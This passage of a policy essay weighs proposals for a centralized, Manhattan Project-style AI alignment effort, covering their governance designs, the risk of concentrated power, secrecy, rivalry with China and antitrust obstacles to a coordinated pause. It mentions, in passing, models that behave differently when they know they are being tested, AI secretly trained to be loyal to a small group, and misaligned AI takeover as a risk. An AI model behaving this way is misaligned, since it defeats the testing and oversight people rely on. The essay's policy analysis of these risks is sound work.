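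The foundation wanted the government to train models larger than any company could profitably build, including some trained to misbehave, so that researchers could study dangerous behavior years early. It did not want to slow AI down. It estimated that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money and that training GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million. The same budget would therefore have paid for at least 120 models like GPT-4, though training the largest models now costs far more.

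Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a US government takeover of all AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should happen, but asks how to make it less dangerous if it does. In her proposal, Congress would give legal authority to a board of technical experts, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model or letting staff use it. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, and teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

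Other government proposals are mainly about beating China. In late 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-style initiative to fund AI at least as smart as people (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how a national project could work. It concentrates on preventing theft and sabotage, and treats control of the AI as one of several unsolved problems.

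The main proposals of 2026 would leave the companies separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, immediately committed the company to the first step.

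The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a fallback he calls Plan C, in case the world fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together just before reaching superintelligence and use their most advanced models for alignment research. This crash program could last only as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals, perhaps two months or six.

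| Proposal | What it would centralize | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|
| Van Merwijk | Research and the building of an aligned AGI | Not specified |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Safety rules, joint research and the riskiest training | A civilian government agency |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | All AGI development | The US government, with an expert board |
| Harris and Harris | Development of superintelligence and its security | A project with US government backing |
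| Amodei | Safety standards and limits on pace | Companies and democratic governments |
| Alexander | The timing of a pause | The leading companies together |

### The case for one project

A single project could give all its researchers access to the same frontier models, which outsiders now lack. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask the company's product executives for people and computing power, but the director of a single project could move both to alignment directly.

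A single alignment project could pay for work that no company has a commercial reason to do. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of models that are easier to understand but perform worse. In 2023 companies were not eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. Such models might prove useless, but finding out would require training a large one.

The argument about racing is probably the most important. A company that finds its safety methods failing can stop its own work and warn the government, but it cannot stop its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI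 and Google made illegal agreement*). A government that ran the only project could set one threshold for stopping, and no domestic rival would gain from ignoring it.

However, most of these benefits do not require a single research director. A government could buy computing power for outside researchers, require companies to give them access, and impose the same stopping rules on everyone. The exception is the ability to concentrate people on one approach, which helps only if the director knows which approach to choose.

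### Is there enough to build on?

Van Merwijk himself doubted that a project could have succeeded in 2022. Too few leading scientists agreed on what the problem was, so even very large sums would not have persuaded them to work on it seriously. There was also no roadmap. He doubted that even 40 top scientists with plenty of money could solve alignment in a few years, partly because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people.

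A commenter on his post compared this with the atomic bomb. The commenter argued that in 1942 the main things physicists didn't know were how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast a plant could separate it. If a bomb needed 50 kilograms and the plants produced 25 a year, the first bomb would take two years. This estimate leaves out a great deal, including the trouble with plutonium, but nobody can make even a rough estimate like it for alignment.

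Van Merwijk's first condition is much closer to being met now. Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day. The state of the roadmap is less clear. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

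He may be right, but researchers can have plenty of useful experiments to run without knowing which of them lead to a solution. His argument makes a much stronger case for giving alignment research in general more time and money than for a project that has to choose a plan and move everyone onto it.

### Whom should the director trust?

Vannevar Bush faced a version of this problem before General Groves took over the atomic bomb project. The physicists who told him that a bomb was feasible were also asking him for money, and fission was so new that there were hardly any neutral experts. In 1941 he had engineers added to a review committee, hoping for a realistic estimate of time and cost. The engineers refused to give one because they had too little data. Arthur Compton, the physicist leading the review, then suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.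 His time estimate was right, but his cost estimate was far too low.

Bush dealt with this partly by waiting for the results of cheap experiments. By the time Groves had to choose between methods, he could check a good deal without being a physicist. He could see whether a plant produced enriched uranium, and in 1944 a measurement ruled out the plutonium gun.

The director of an alignment project would have fewer such checks. One team might report that its model never deceived its testers, and another that its AI systems would report one another's misconduct. A third might plan to have AI systems do the alignment research. Critics might reply that none of this would hold for a model that is much smarter than its testers and knows when it is being tested. Both sides would have credentials, and the director could not settle the dispute by visiting a factory.

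A good test can make an approved approach much more likely to be sound. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten approaches is sound, and that reviewers approve 80 percent of the sound ones and 30 percent of the others. Of 100 approaches, they approve 8 sound ones and 27 unsound ones, so only 23 percent of the approved approaches are sound. A decisive experiment that cut mistaken approvals to 1 percent of unsound approaches would raise that share to about 90 percent, whereas giving the director more authority would change neither figure.

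Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams argue before the board, with evidence, that each step is safe. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the teams, but somebody still has to choose the board from a field whose members disagree. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests giving existing alignment groups a large say over priorities, or even recruiting them to run the project. These groups know the subject best, but the cancer virus program showed the risk of letting people who do the work also review it.

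Giving each approach its own team is a better answer, because the director does not have to choose a winner early. The teams could also state in advance which results would count against their approach. But a project run this way would resemble a generous set of research grants with shared computers more than Los Alamos after the summer of 1944. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal uses the Manhattan name but calls for roughly this, with much more money for many neglected approaches at once.

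### Concentrated power

The most careful analysis of centralization is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concludes that nobody should be confident that merging the West's AGI projects would be good. Its tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have more resources than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the incentive to expose misconduct. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world might get only weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government. Forethought worries that under these conditions a small group could more easily seize permanent control, for example by secretly training its AI to be loyal to them.

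The government could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought thinks such rules would be less reliable than competition, because a company has to sell good products to survive, while a government can change its own rules. It had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

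Forethought also expects smaller benefits from a single project than supporters do. Regulation could reduce racing between separate companies, and competition sometimes encourages safety, as when a company publishes safety research to look more responsible than its rivals. But Forethought acknowledges that good regulation may be unlikely, which would make the case for a single project stronger.

The case for a single project depends heavily on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. Suppose centralizing cuts that risk by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 percent, centralizing removes two points of risk and adds three. At 40 percent, it removes eight and adds three. Forethought's paper puts the risk from misalignment below 10 percent and says centralizing is unlikely to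 reduce it much. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder could accept the paper's reasoning about power and still favor a single project.

Their objection is to a project that builds AGI, and it is much weaker against one that only studies alignment. But alignment researchers need the most capable models, so such a project would have to get them from companies or train its own. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed that the government train larger models than any company does, which would make the problem of power as serious as it is for a project that builds AGI.

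Forethought describes two intermediate designs. In the first, a central project would train the basic models and test their safety, but would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In the second, companies would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The second design would let that body block such training without giving anyone control of all the research, which is closer to Apollo's change boards than to the Manhattan Project.

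### Secrecy and rivals

The Manhattan Project's secrecy protected it from critics but failed to keep out Soviet spies. According to Wellerstein's essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Bush and Roosevelt deliberately kept Congress uninformed, and officials sent away members who tried to investigate. The project's purpose also changed without much debate. Officials began the bomb to deter Germany and ended up using it on Japan, and when some Chicago scientists tried to discuss this, nobody in power took them seriously. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb.

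Secrecy could particularly harm alignment research because outsiders sometimes notice what insiders miss. For example, Redwood Research could criticize Anthropic's training errors only because Anthropic had disclosed them.

A project could keep its models secret and still publish its safety methods and failures. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes ways for employees to report problems and respond to them. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, much as any Toyota assembly worker can stop the production line, though longer pauses would need approval from higher up. Employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve them. Urgent warnings would go to the board and the president through a system like one the US government set up in 1959. Within a year, the 1959 system had cut the time critical intelligence took to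 reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These measures address a real weakness, since NASA's administrator had apparently not heard of the Phillips report on Apollo's main contractor until after the fire. But an employee whose career and security clearance depend on the project cannot fully replace an independent critic.

Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks that nobody can yet make a complete safety argument for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A crash program's leaders would find pausing very hard, because their job is to finish on time.

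The other danger is how rivals would react. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warned against a Manhattan Project for AI in *The Economist* (CAIS, *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*, 2025). Forethought explains that China might respond by centralizing its own development, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. If combining computing power gave the United States a larger lead, it could slow down later and still be ahead. But if China sped up just as much, the lead would not grow, and leaders who had justified the project as a race would find it harder to pause.

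Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun and that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. That claim is hard to assess because their evidence is partly anonymous interviews. Still, poor security would leave the United States with little lead to use for safety work. But they also want the project to disrupt similar projects abroad, which seems more likely to provoke a rival than anything an alignment laboratory would do. A project that built no frontier models and published its methods would give China less reason to respond.

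### What the Manhattan label means

The name "Manhattan Project" is now used for both a plan to control AI and a plan to build it first. Wellerstein objects that people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually mean only a large government investment, and forget that the original was secret, far over budget and barely accountable. He would accept another one only against a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. Many advocates think AI is such a threat, so they and Wellerstein may disagree less about when such a project is justified than about how dangerous AI is.

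Gibbons (2026) also argues, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral prefers the Human Genome Project as a model. Wellerstein also considers this long collaboration as an alternative. It was more open than the Manhattan Project and produced tools that many others could use. But its scientists knew what a finished genome would look like, so it is no better a guide to research whose answer is unknown.

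### Coordination among companies

If a single project is too risky and open competition is too fast, the companies could stay separate but coordinate. The main legal obstacle in the United States is antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is free to slow down on its own, but an agreement among rivals to slow down could look like a deal to sell customers a worse product.

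Amodei anticipated the antitrust objection and asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in AP, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public statements, and the employees' statement in July, were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The companies could presumably reply that endorsing an idea in public is not an agreement to carry it out.

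Officials showed little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators, however, had tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360 later reported, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption and that the administration was accusing them of trying to protect themselves from competition.

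The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can gain from a rule that slows everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest ways to hold safety talks without one. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and Amodei also asked for outside evaluators who could check whether his own company kept its promises.

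Much of the work may not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. The experts considered whether existing law already covers such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

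Companies that share a method for detecting deception do not reduce what customers can buy, so they probably face much less legal risk than companies that agree to delay a model. The law is therefore a weak excuse for not sharing alignment research, but it is a serious obstacle to Alexander's Plan C, which depends on competitors agreeing among themselves to pause.

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also objects to that plan, for reasons unrelated to antitrust. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues that it amounts to the same thing as more openly domineering plans to stay ahead, because in each case a small group decides that it is good and speeds up to keep its lead. Buterin has only medium confidence in this argument. Alexander answers that Plan C is for a world where the race continues anyway, and that it is hard to think of a better use of whatever lead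 exists.

In late September, President Trump, who had rejected calls for regulation, signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it does not put anyone in charge of alignment research.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier AI development, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), OpenAI also wants to pace development. A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would not need an agreement with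 one another to slow down.
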